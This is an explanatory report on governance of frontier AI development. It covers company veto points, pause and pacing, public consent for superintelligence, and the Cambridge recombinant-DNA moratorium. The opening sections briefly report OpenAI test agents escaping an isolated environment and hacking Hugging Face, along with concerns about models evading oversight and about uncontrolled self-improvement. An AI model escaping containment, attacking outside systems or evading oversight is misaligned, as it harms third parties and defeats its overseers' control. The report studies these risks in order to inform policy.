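# Public input and democratic control over decisions to pause or continue frontier AI development

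## Who decides today whether a frontier AI model is built

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Only a few companies develop such models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI. Their models answer questions and write software, and increasingly they work as agents, using software tools to pursue a task with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The incident intensified the argument over whether developers should slow down or stop, and who should make that decision.

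At present, the companies that develop frontier AI models decide whether to build them. Lazar and Pascal (2023) wrote in *AGI and Democracy* that the choice lies with "a few people at very few companies". They thought this undemocratic even with good safety rules, because nobody has asked the public whether it wants artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at any cognitive task). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, raised a narrower doubt in a WBOI interview, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She questioned whether the public can trust companies with a competitor close behind to weigh the risk as the public would. OpenAI's leadership concedes part of the point in *People must remain in control of the future*, which says that society must settle how far AI should exceed human intelligence but proposes no procedure for doing so.

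### Six decisions in the life of a model

Building a model begins with an order for computing power, either chips for the developer's own data centre or rented capacity. The chief executive proposes the spending and the board approves it. Investors supply the money. AI companies in California raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, according to an August count in the L.A. Times, and half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors who refuse are usually turning down a company rather than a particular model, and Lazar and Pascal expect the billions already invested to create pressure to build. A local planning authority can refuse the data centre, but it assesses the building and its demand for power and water rather than the model, and the developer can build elsewhere.

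Pretraining comes next, the long computation in which a model learns to predict text. In the United States, no regulator has to approve its start, although some bills would impose duties on runs above a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations. The company decides whether to start and gives its own explanation for the decision. For example, Anthropic postponed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

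In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. OpenAI has set out in some detail who can veto its RL runs. Its September 2026 guidelines require the team behind a frontier RL run to write a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe enough. A colleague then writes a dissenting report, and the team must reply to it. The senior reviewers all work for OpenAI. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). Staff must pause training if they cannot dismiss a safety alert as false within 30 minutes (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A central "Control Room" can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

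Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each move from research to internal deployment to external deployment. A Safety Advisory Group of staff "may" review the result, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Public law covers internal deployment only in part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's frontier AI act and the EU AI Act, applies to models in external use and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model evades oversight.

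A developer can also use the model to help build its successor by having it write training code or run experiments. OpenAI's three stages include no separate review for this, so the decision is treated as research or ordinary internal use. This worries some industry leaders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and Meta's Alexandr Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

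Outsiders have had the most effect at the release stage. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive on two models already on the market, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the episode an escalation in the use of such controls. The directive barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone to comply, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

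A committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay launches since September 2024, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. A lawsuit by Florida alleges that in May 2024, before the committee had this authority, chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

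Courts can in principle intervene in a model's development, before its release. California has sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests models, and the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

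Boards can overrule or dismiss a chief executive at any of the six points. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and Lazar and Pascal cite that crisis as an example of money setting the agenda. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect a majority of the company's directors over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside counsel. The trust appoints its own new members, most recently former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, according to Anthropic. Voters do not elect or remove the trustees, directors or chief executives at either company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

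| Decision | Who can say no inside the company | Who can say no outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying compute | Chief executive, board | Investors, by withholding money; a planning authority, by refusing the building |
| Starting pretraining | Chief executive, board | No US regulator in advance; a court, after a lawsuit |
| Reinforcement learning | Chief executive, board; at OpenAI also each senior reviewer, and staff on an uncleared alert | A court, after a lawsuit |
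| Internal deployment | Chief executive, safety reviewers, board | A court, after a lawsuit; existing safety law covers some internal use |
| Building the successor | As for internal deployment, with no separate review at OpenAI | A court, after a lawsuit |
| Release | Chief executive, board or its safety committee | The US government, through export controls; a court, after a lawsuit |

### Pause, halt, pacing and delayed release

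People use "pause" to mean several different things. Strictly, a pause is a temporary stop to a named activity. For example, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened the security of its research environments and expanded its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

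A halt has no set end, and the developer lifts it only when stated conditions hold. In November Pachocki proposed a halt in which developers would agree on capability limits and not cross them until their ability to monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, as bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported. Real cases can fall in between. In August OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until it had validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. The hold had no end date, and only OpenAI could judge when it had enough evidence.

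Pacing means slowing development on purpose without stopping it. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* quotes Altman as saying, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". The frontier companies had all adopted the term by August, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called it "anodyne". Requiring a safety case before each large run is pacing because it takes time.

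When a developer delays a release, the model already exists but the public has to wait for it. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in this way in the autumn of 2026. A delay keeps the model from customers, but it does not by itself restrict training or internal use. Testing carries risks too, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at the time.

### Public input and democratic control

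Public input gives decision-makers views they may disregard, whereas democratic control gives the public or its representatives the power to make or overturn the decision. Lazar and Pascal attribute the difference to control of the agenda, since whoever accepts input also chooses which matters are open to it.

Public participation is usually measured on a spectrum from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2, 2022), which has five levels, from informing people to letting them decide. Each level includes a promise to the public. Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, plans to release a new model.

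- **Inform:** Larkfield publishes a plain account of the model's risks and its release date.
- **Consult:** it posts a draft release plan, takes comments and reports how they influenced the result.
- **Involve:** it holds workshops with nurses and teachers while it is still drawing up the options.
- **Collaborate:** a citizens' group and Larkfield's staff write the plan together, and the company follows the group's advice as far as it can.
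- **Empower:** the group votes, and Larkfield does what the vote says.

IAP2 regards every level of public participation as legitimate in the right circumstances, but in 1969 the planning scholar Arnstein, in *Arnstein Ladder of Participation*, called it tokenism when people advise and the powerful keep the right to decide. Governments have struggled even with consultation. Australia received 510 submissions on AI policy, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, but *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) found that officials in all three countries did little to respond to them.

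IAP2's scale doesn't cover who raises the question. The Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) does. It grades how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company, has given to a democratic process. In the examples below, Larkfield is deciding whether to start a very large training run.

| Level | Power of the democratic process | Invented example |
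|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Larkfield's chief executive approves the run alone. |
| L1 | Informs the company | Larkfield asks 500 randomly chosen people for their views, then does what it thinks best. |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that stands unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | A citizens' panel writes conditions for the run. They apply unless two-thirds of the board reject them within 30 days. |
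| L3 | Binds the company, within its remit and where feasible | The panel votes against the run, and Larkfield cannot overrule it. |
| L4 | Starts automatically on a set condition, and binds | Any run ten times larger than the last one convenes a panel, whether Larkfield likes it or not. |
| L5 | Also governs when and how such processes run | An elected council can change the trigger, the panel's size and the rules of appeal. |

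Consulting, involving and collaborating correspond roughly to L1, and empowering corresponds to L3. By the definitions above, control begins at L3, because at L2 the company can still refuse. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that one company could place different decisions at different levels, such as model releases at L2. They think the case for giving power away is strongest when a decision burdens third parties, those people cannot opt out, and the stakes justify the effort. A decision to train a frontier model plainly meets the first two conditions.

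The third is more open to dispute. One objection is that democratic processes would slow AI and give undemocratic states an advantage. Ovadya and colleagues reply that a well-designed process need not be slow. They also warn against moving up the levels too early, since a binding vote by badly informed people can be worse than advice. A binding decision also need not be democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding rulings on individual posts but was not designed to represent the public.

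The levels also depend on an authority agreeing to give up power, and a company's promise of L3 means little if the company can take it back. A legislature can bind a developer by statute without the developer's agreement, which is democratic control through representatives.

### Verifiable and enforceable promises

A promise can be verifiable without being enforceable, or enforceable without being verifiable. It is verifiable if someone can check it without relying on the promiser's word, and enforceable if someone can force the promiser to keep it or punish a breach.

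In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its systems, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Within the limits of that access, the evaluators could check whether OpenAI's safeguards work as it claims and publish what they find. But the terms ITPro describes don't let them stop a training run or otherwise enforce OpenAI's promises about its safeguards.

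California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive. A court could issue orders and impose penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation. But the attorney general, Rob Bonta, says in the complaint that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them, the Associated Press reported. A court can make a company disclose documents only after someone has sued.

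A delayed release is easy to verify because anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale, whereas a pause in training happens inside a data centre. Pachocki's proposed limits would be even harder to verify. They rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and outsiders cannot verify the figures that OpenAI has published, according to InfoCom. Competitors have the same problem, and OpenAI complained that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

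Any promise or rule about stopping therefore raises four questions: who can stop what, what triggers a stop, who can check compliance, and what happens after a breach. Under OpenAI's rule on safety alerts, for example, the company's safety, security and research teams can stop a training run or an evaluation if they cannot dismiss an alert as false within 30 minutes. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, can check compliance because the September guidelines give them access to the safety cases and give auditors access to the evidence. If there is a breach, the guidelines hold the senior leader in charge of the run responsible, and safety counts in that leader's performance review.

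## The Statement on Superintelligence and the case for requiring public consent

OpenAI's rules on stopping leave the decision to OpenAI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, proposed that developers should not be the ones to decide whether to build superintelligence. Its Statement on Superintelligence is about thirty words long. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted until most scientists in the field agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

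FLI has described superintelligence in two ways that do not quite match. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes the Statement's preamble, which describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes AI that outperforms everyone on "most" such tasks. A model that beat every human at research and programming but negotiated badly might therefore count as superintelligence under the announcement but not under the preamble.

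The statement's signatories rarely appear on the same list. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for computing, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did the retired admiral Mike Mullen, two evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, wrote to the heads of all the major US developers but didn't expect them to sign. He told Castanet that he wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in.

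### A demand without a procedure

The Statement does not say who would impose the prohibition, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not. It also does not specify which public has to agree, by what majority, or who would measure the agreement.

The AI policy analyst Dean Ball thought these gaps were fatal. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, collects the exchange that followed. Ball argued that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign. He said that without worldwide coordination someone would build superintelligence anyway, and that a body strong enough to stop everyone would itself hold dangerous power. He also could not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe".

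Tegmark replied that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Another of Ball's critics pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without putting all power in one place. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Campaigns do often begin with a principle, as Tegmark suggests, but a legislature had to set an age before inspectors could enforce the ban. thezvi reads the Statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. Even on that reading, someone has to estimate the chance for each large training run, and at present the developer does this.

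FLI and its allies have since become more specific about safety than about consent. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeated both conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). That September FLI's current president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country for four things:

- licences that developers must obtain before development and again before release
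- liability for companies, including criminal liability for executives
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

These demands specify who would stop a developer and the consequences of a breach, but none gives the public a vote. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, called the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". His description covers the scientific condition but not the requirement for public buy-in, which needs a separate defence.

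### The pause that FLI asked for in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made a narrower request two and a half years before the Statement. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. Signatories included Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures, and the Statement had 134,015 by August 2026.

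| | 2023 letter | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly agrees to it |
| Who stops it | Developers, or governments if developers do not act quickly | Not stated |
| Who checks | Not stated | Not stated |
| What follows a breach | Not stated | Not stated |

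The letter's signatories said that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but they did not ask for public approval before training resumed. They wanted the pause to be "verifiable", but Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, suggested that a pause could cover training runs above a compute threshold.

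No major developer paused, and Musk was founding an AI company at the time. A year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. He also listed what governments had done since the letter: President Biden's executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable, but said regulators from Europe to China were racing to finish their rules, so at least some of that work was already under way.

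The letter also had downsides. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. thezvi complains that opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

### The argument for public consent

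The case for giving the public a power to refuse has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a grave risk.
2. People should have a say in decisions that expose them to a grave risk.
3. Developers have no mandate to make this decision for everyone.
4. The public should therefore be able to refuse.

Several heads of AI companies have accepted that AI poses a grave risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics think that superintelligence is distant or impossible and that companies inflate what their products can do. If they are right, thezvi replies, a reasonable prohibition would hardly affect AI development for years. This reply works only if the prohibition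 is as narrow as he assumes, which Ball doubts. But the risk can be grave without being certain, since a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

The case for requiring public consent rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle: everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies a version of this principle, taken from Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas, to AI. A *Harvard Law Review* chapter, *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, likewise argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its impact.

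Stated this broadly, the principle applies to too many decisions. A bakery that cuts its prices affects the bakery across the road, but nobody thinks the rival should get a vote on the cut. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that applying the principle consistently would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

The ethics of imposing risk supports a narrower argument for requiring public consent. People endanger one another constantly, for instance by driving, and if everyone could veto every risk to themselves, no one could drive. Driving is defensible because most of those at risk also benefit from it, the law limits the danger, and drivers impose roughly similar risks on each other. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued more generally that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's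 advantage.

A race to superintelligence does not fit this description well. A few companies create the risk and collect most of the early profit, while people who never use their products share the danger and cannot opt out. Hansson's test does not by itself require a vote, since strict safety rules and a share of the gains might make the arrangement fair. But someone has to decide whether it is fair, and a developer with billions invested is poorly placed to do so.

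Lazar and Pascal argue that a company's board cannot represent the societies that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would transform, even if the company's charter is public-spirited. They call for a "democratic greenlight" before anyone builds AGI, and they cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose.

The obvious objection is that companies do not usually need a public mandate. People may do what the law does not forbid, and a publisher does not need a vote to bring out a book. One could also argue that the public has already chosen. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Voters have also elected legislatures that could have banned frontier training and did not.

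The philosopher Himmelreich (2022) gives the most developed defence of this side in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. He opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that it rests on weak grounds and duplicates existing governance, and that mass participation uses up resources. He would rather make existing public institutions more democratic.

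The market half of the objection is weak. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has not agreed to whatever OpenAI trains next, and people who don't use it haven't agreed to anything. As an essay at New Global Politics argues, wide access to a technology is different from a fair and equal procedure for deciding about it. The legal half is stronger, but legislatures have long made exceptions to the usual freedom to act without permission when an activity endangers bystanders. Airlines and nuclear operators, for example, need a licence before they start operating.

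Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions also fits a public veto better than it first appears, because a parliament could exercise the veto through a licensing law, without a referendum or new assembly. His objections about cost and duplication apply to public involvement in every choice about AI, but much less to a single power to refuse. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they grant that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

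### From a say to a power to refuse

Having a say can mean only being heard, so a right to a say is not enough to show that public consent should be required. The usual model for consent is medicine, where each patient can refuse an operation. Nobody can refuse superintelligence for themselves alone, and if every person held a veto, one objector among eight billion could block it for ever. "Public consent" therefore has to mean a collective decision, and some people will bear the risk against their will. The reason to give the public a power to refuse, rather than just a hearing, is that the harm could be permanent. Voters could not reverse human extinction at the next election as they could a bad tax.

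Critics doubt that lay people know enough to decide whether superintelligence should be built. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts democratic ways of choosing an AI's values with epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. An epistocrat would argue that experts should also decide whether to build superintelligence, because most voters cannot assess a safety case.

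Under the Statement, scientists judge whether a system would be safe and controllable, and the public judges whether it wants the system. Expertise in machine learning does not settle how much risk to accept for a cure for cancer, or whether people want to live alongside something that outperforms them. An essay published by Publix argues more generally that good collective decisions about AI need judgements about values as well as technical skill. Voters would still have to understand the scientists' conclusions. One proposed remedy is citizens' assemblies, which give randomly chosen people time and expert evidence.

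A more practical worry is that lawmaking is slow. Aguirre conceded in 2024 that the technology had advanced faster than regulation. Delay currently favours developers, because they may train models while a legislature debates. Under a prohibition, delay would hold them back, because they could not proceed until the public agreed. A legislature would still have to pass the prohibition at its usual pace, but it could then let an agency act quickly. Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer in June 2026 because of a single export-control directive.

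Refusing consent can also harm people. Bengio said in Hardin's announcement that advances in AI could unlock solutions to major global challenges. A patient who dies waiting for one of those solutions suffers as great a loss as anyone can. Aguirre replies that narrower, controllable systems can deliver the benefits. That may be true of many cures, but nobody knows whether it is true of all. A prohibition could also last a very long time. One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions.

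Probably none did, though few of them threatened everyone at once. The patient's claim is a good reason to review a refusal regularly and to count patients among the people affected, but it does not show that a company should decide on their behalf.

### Which public decides

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asked whether a global process for choosing AI's values should represent individuals or states. If each state had one vote, Iceland would count as much as India. Giving every person a vote would put about a third of the votes in India and China, and the Chinese government does not let its citizens vote freely on such questions.

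Most frontier developers are American, so in practice US voters and officials have the most power over them. But Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and it seems wrong for them to accept a risk of extinction on everyone else's behalf. A country that forbids superintelligence on its own territory may deny others a benefit, but it exposes them to no new danger. Its voters can therefore refuse superintelligence without claiming to speak for the world, whereas approving it would need much wider agreement. The practical weakness of a national ban is that developers elsewhere can carry on.

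Governments are far from any wider agreement. In September 2026, according to Aguirre, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

Landemore, a political theorist, proposes consulting people worldwide directly, in three tiers. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, which could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. Participants would then deliberate online to correct the draft. Finally, citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the draft. The result would carry moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.

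That is public input by the definitions used here, and she acknowledges its limits. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and the models that would summarise their answers tend to flatten moral differences between cultures. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them. The comparison suits a charter that people can amend much better than it suits permission to build superintelligence, because if the risk materialises there may be no later generation to make the correction.

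### Three tests of "strong public buy-in"

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, wants to build superintelligence in the United States, and scientists broadly agree that it can do so safely. The country holds a referendum, and 55 per cent vote yes. If turnout is 60 per cent, about a third of eligible voters have approved the plan.

Fifty-five per cent is enough to elect a government, but "strong" suggests a larger majority. Masley warns in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* against treating a majority's values as those of the whole people and pressing minorities to go along. A two-thirds rule would protect the minority, but it would also let 34 per cent keep the prohibition in place. That is easier to justify here than for ordinary laws, since the country can vote again the year after a no but may be unable to reverse a yes. The threshold has to be set before the vote, or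 each side will pick one it can meet.

Suppose 70 per cent of the public approve in January. Larkfield begins a ten-month training run, an accident follows in June, and 60 per cent then want the run stopped. The Statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but not for reinstating it. Treating January's vote as final would leave the June majority with no power, but few investors would fund a run that any bad poll could cancel. A law could require fresh approval at set points, such as before pretraining, before internal deployment and before release. The early points matter most, because no vote can recall a model that has escaped its developer's control or that thousands of people have copied.

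Most people might approve after seeing little beyond advertising, while a minority who have studied the matter object. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remembers hearing people at the company say that they had to "sell the public on AGI", according to thezvi. Requiring public consent before developers can build gives them another reason to sell the public on the technology. Giving extra weight to well-informed votes would not solve this, because whoever wrote the test of knowledge could shape the result.

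The Statement protects an informed minority only when its members are scientists who doubt that the system is safe, because their dissent can prevent a consensus. If scientists consider a system safe and an inattentive majority strongly approves of it, both conditions are met and Larkfield may build it, even if workers who have studied what superintelligence would do to their jobs oppose it.

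## The moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the Cambridge citizens' board, 1974–1977

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether to allow genetic engineering research. To make public consent informed, it first had a board of residents study the research for several months. Biologists had paused some of the same research themselves in 1974, and people who want to slow AI down now cite both episodes.

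### The scientists' pause

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Berg planned to put the result into living *E. coli* but dropped the idea after another scientist raised concerns. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that many laboratories could use. Scientists who heard him speak asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy formed a committee under Berg.

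On 26 July 1974, *Science* published the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974). Its eleven signatories asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories feared that altered *E. coli* could spread among people, but acknowledged that, with few data, they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines, and called for an international conference early the next year.

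That conference opened at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 24 February 1975. About 150 people attended, mostly American scientists, and 16 were journalists, according to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*. The participants recommended ending the pause, requiring stricter containment for riskier experiments, and continuing to prohibit a few. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but soon changed his mind. He voted against the organisers' document, as did Stanley Cohen, another signatory.

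The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976, based largely on the Asilomar conference's recommendations. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, with P4 the strictest. They also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money.

### Cambridge's moratorium

In February 1976, Harvard placed a notice in a local newspaper for a public meeting on its plan to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) found that the notice described a renovation and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* brought their dispute to the attention of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He had fought the university for years and had once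 proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

The council held its first hearing on the day the NIH released its guidelines, and its second on 7 July. It then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned on the issue. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months. In January 1977, the council added another 30 days.

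Other accounts differ on the moratorium's scope and length. Scheffler describes a ban on all recombinant DNA work, and a 1978 *Crimson* article says it lasted nine months. The narrower ban is more likely, because the city asked its review board specifically about P3 research. The council passed a permanent ordinance on 7 February 1977, so the moratorium lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the scientists' own pause.

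### How the review board worked

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council dated 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because each side would try to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and had not already taken a side.

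Sullivan appointed nine residents to the board, listed in Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. They included a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner was the first chairman. Sullivan wanted an unbiased board, but one of his choices, the policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky, was sympathetic to Science for the People. Modern citizens' assemblies usually draw their members by lot, which limits an official's power to shape the result.

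The board could hire consultants, request laboratory plans and obtain reports from Harvard's and MIT's biohazards committees. Sullivan gave it two months, but it did not report until 21 December. Its members met twice a week for four months and ran the proceedings like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They heard and cross-examined scientists on both sides, as *A Controversy On Tape* describes.

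The board decided that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines if laboratories took further precautions:

- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff
- include a community representative, approved by the city, on the institution's biohazards committee
- use especially weakened bacteria, of a grade called EK2 or safer, in every P3 experiment
- test the organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
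- try to detect whether laboratory bacteria were living in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city

The third condition shows how closely the lay members had studied the technical detail. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the combination would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. But Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, who was by then chairman, expected the NIH to move some P4 experiments down to P3. He told Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, that weaker bacteria would add protection without much trouble for researchers. Meselson still praised the board, and so did George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research. This is some evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk, although the board had months to learn and federal guidelines to start from.

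The council adopted the recommendations by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted for the ordinance after his proposal for a complete ban failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also prohibited any experiment that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 containment with EK2 bacteria. The ordinance gave the city far stronger powers than the scientists' 1974 moratorium had given anyone.

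| | Scientists' pause, 1974–75 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop what | Scientists could defer their own experiments | The NIH could refuse to fund work outside the guidelines | The health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules |
| What triggered a stop | An experiment of either type in Berg's letter | An experiment that the guidelines barred, or inadequate containment | A breach, including any experiment above the city's limit |
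| Who could check | Colleagues, informally | Each institution's biohazards committee | A city committee, through site visits and reports from staff |
| What followed a breach | No formal penalty | Loss of NIH funding | A fine of $200 a day and possible closure |

The board could only advise, so it provided public input. Democratic control came from the elected councillors, who could have rejected the board's advice but made it law. The law hindered some research. David Baltimore of MIT complained that it forbade work the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

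### Why the scientists' pause held

Berg's letter set no penalty for ignoring it, yet Grace concludes that scientists universally obeyed it. One reason is that the field was small. The technique was new, and its inventors, Boyer and Cohen, had signed the letter. They and their colleagues could stop the experiments themselves.

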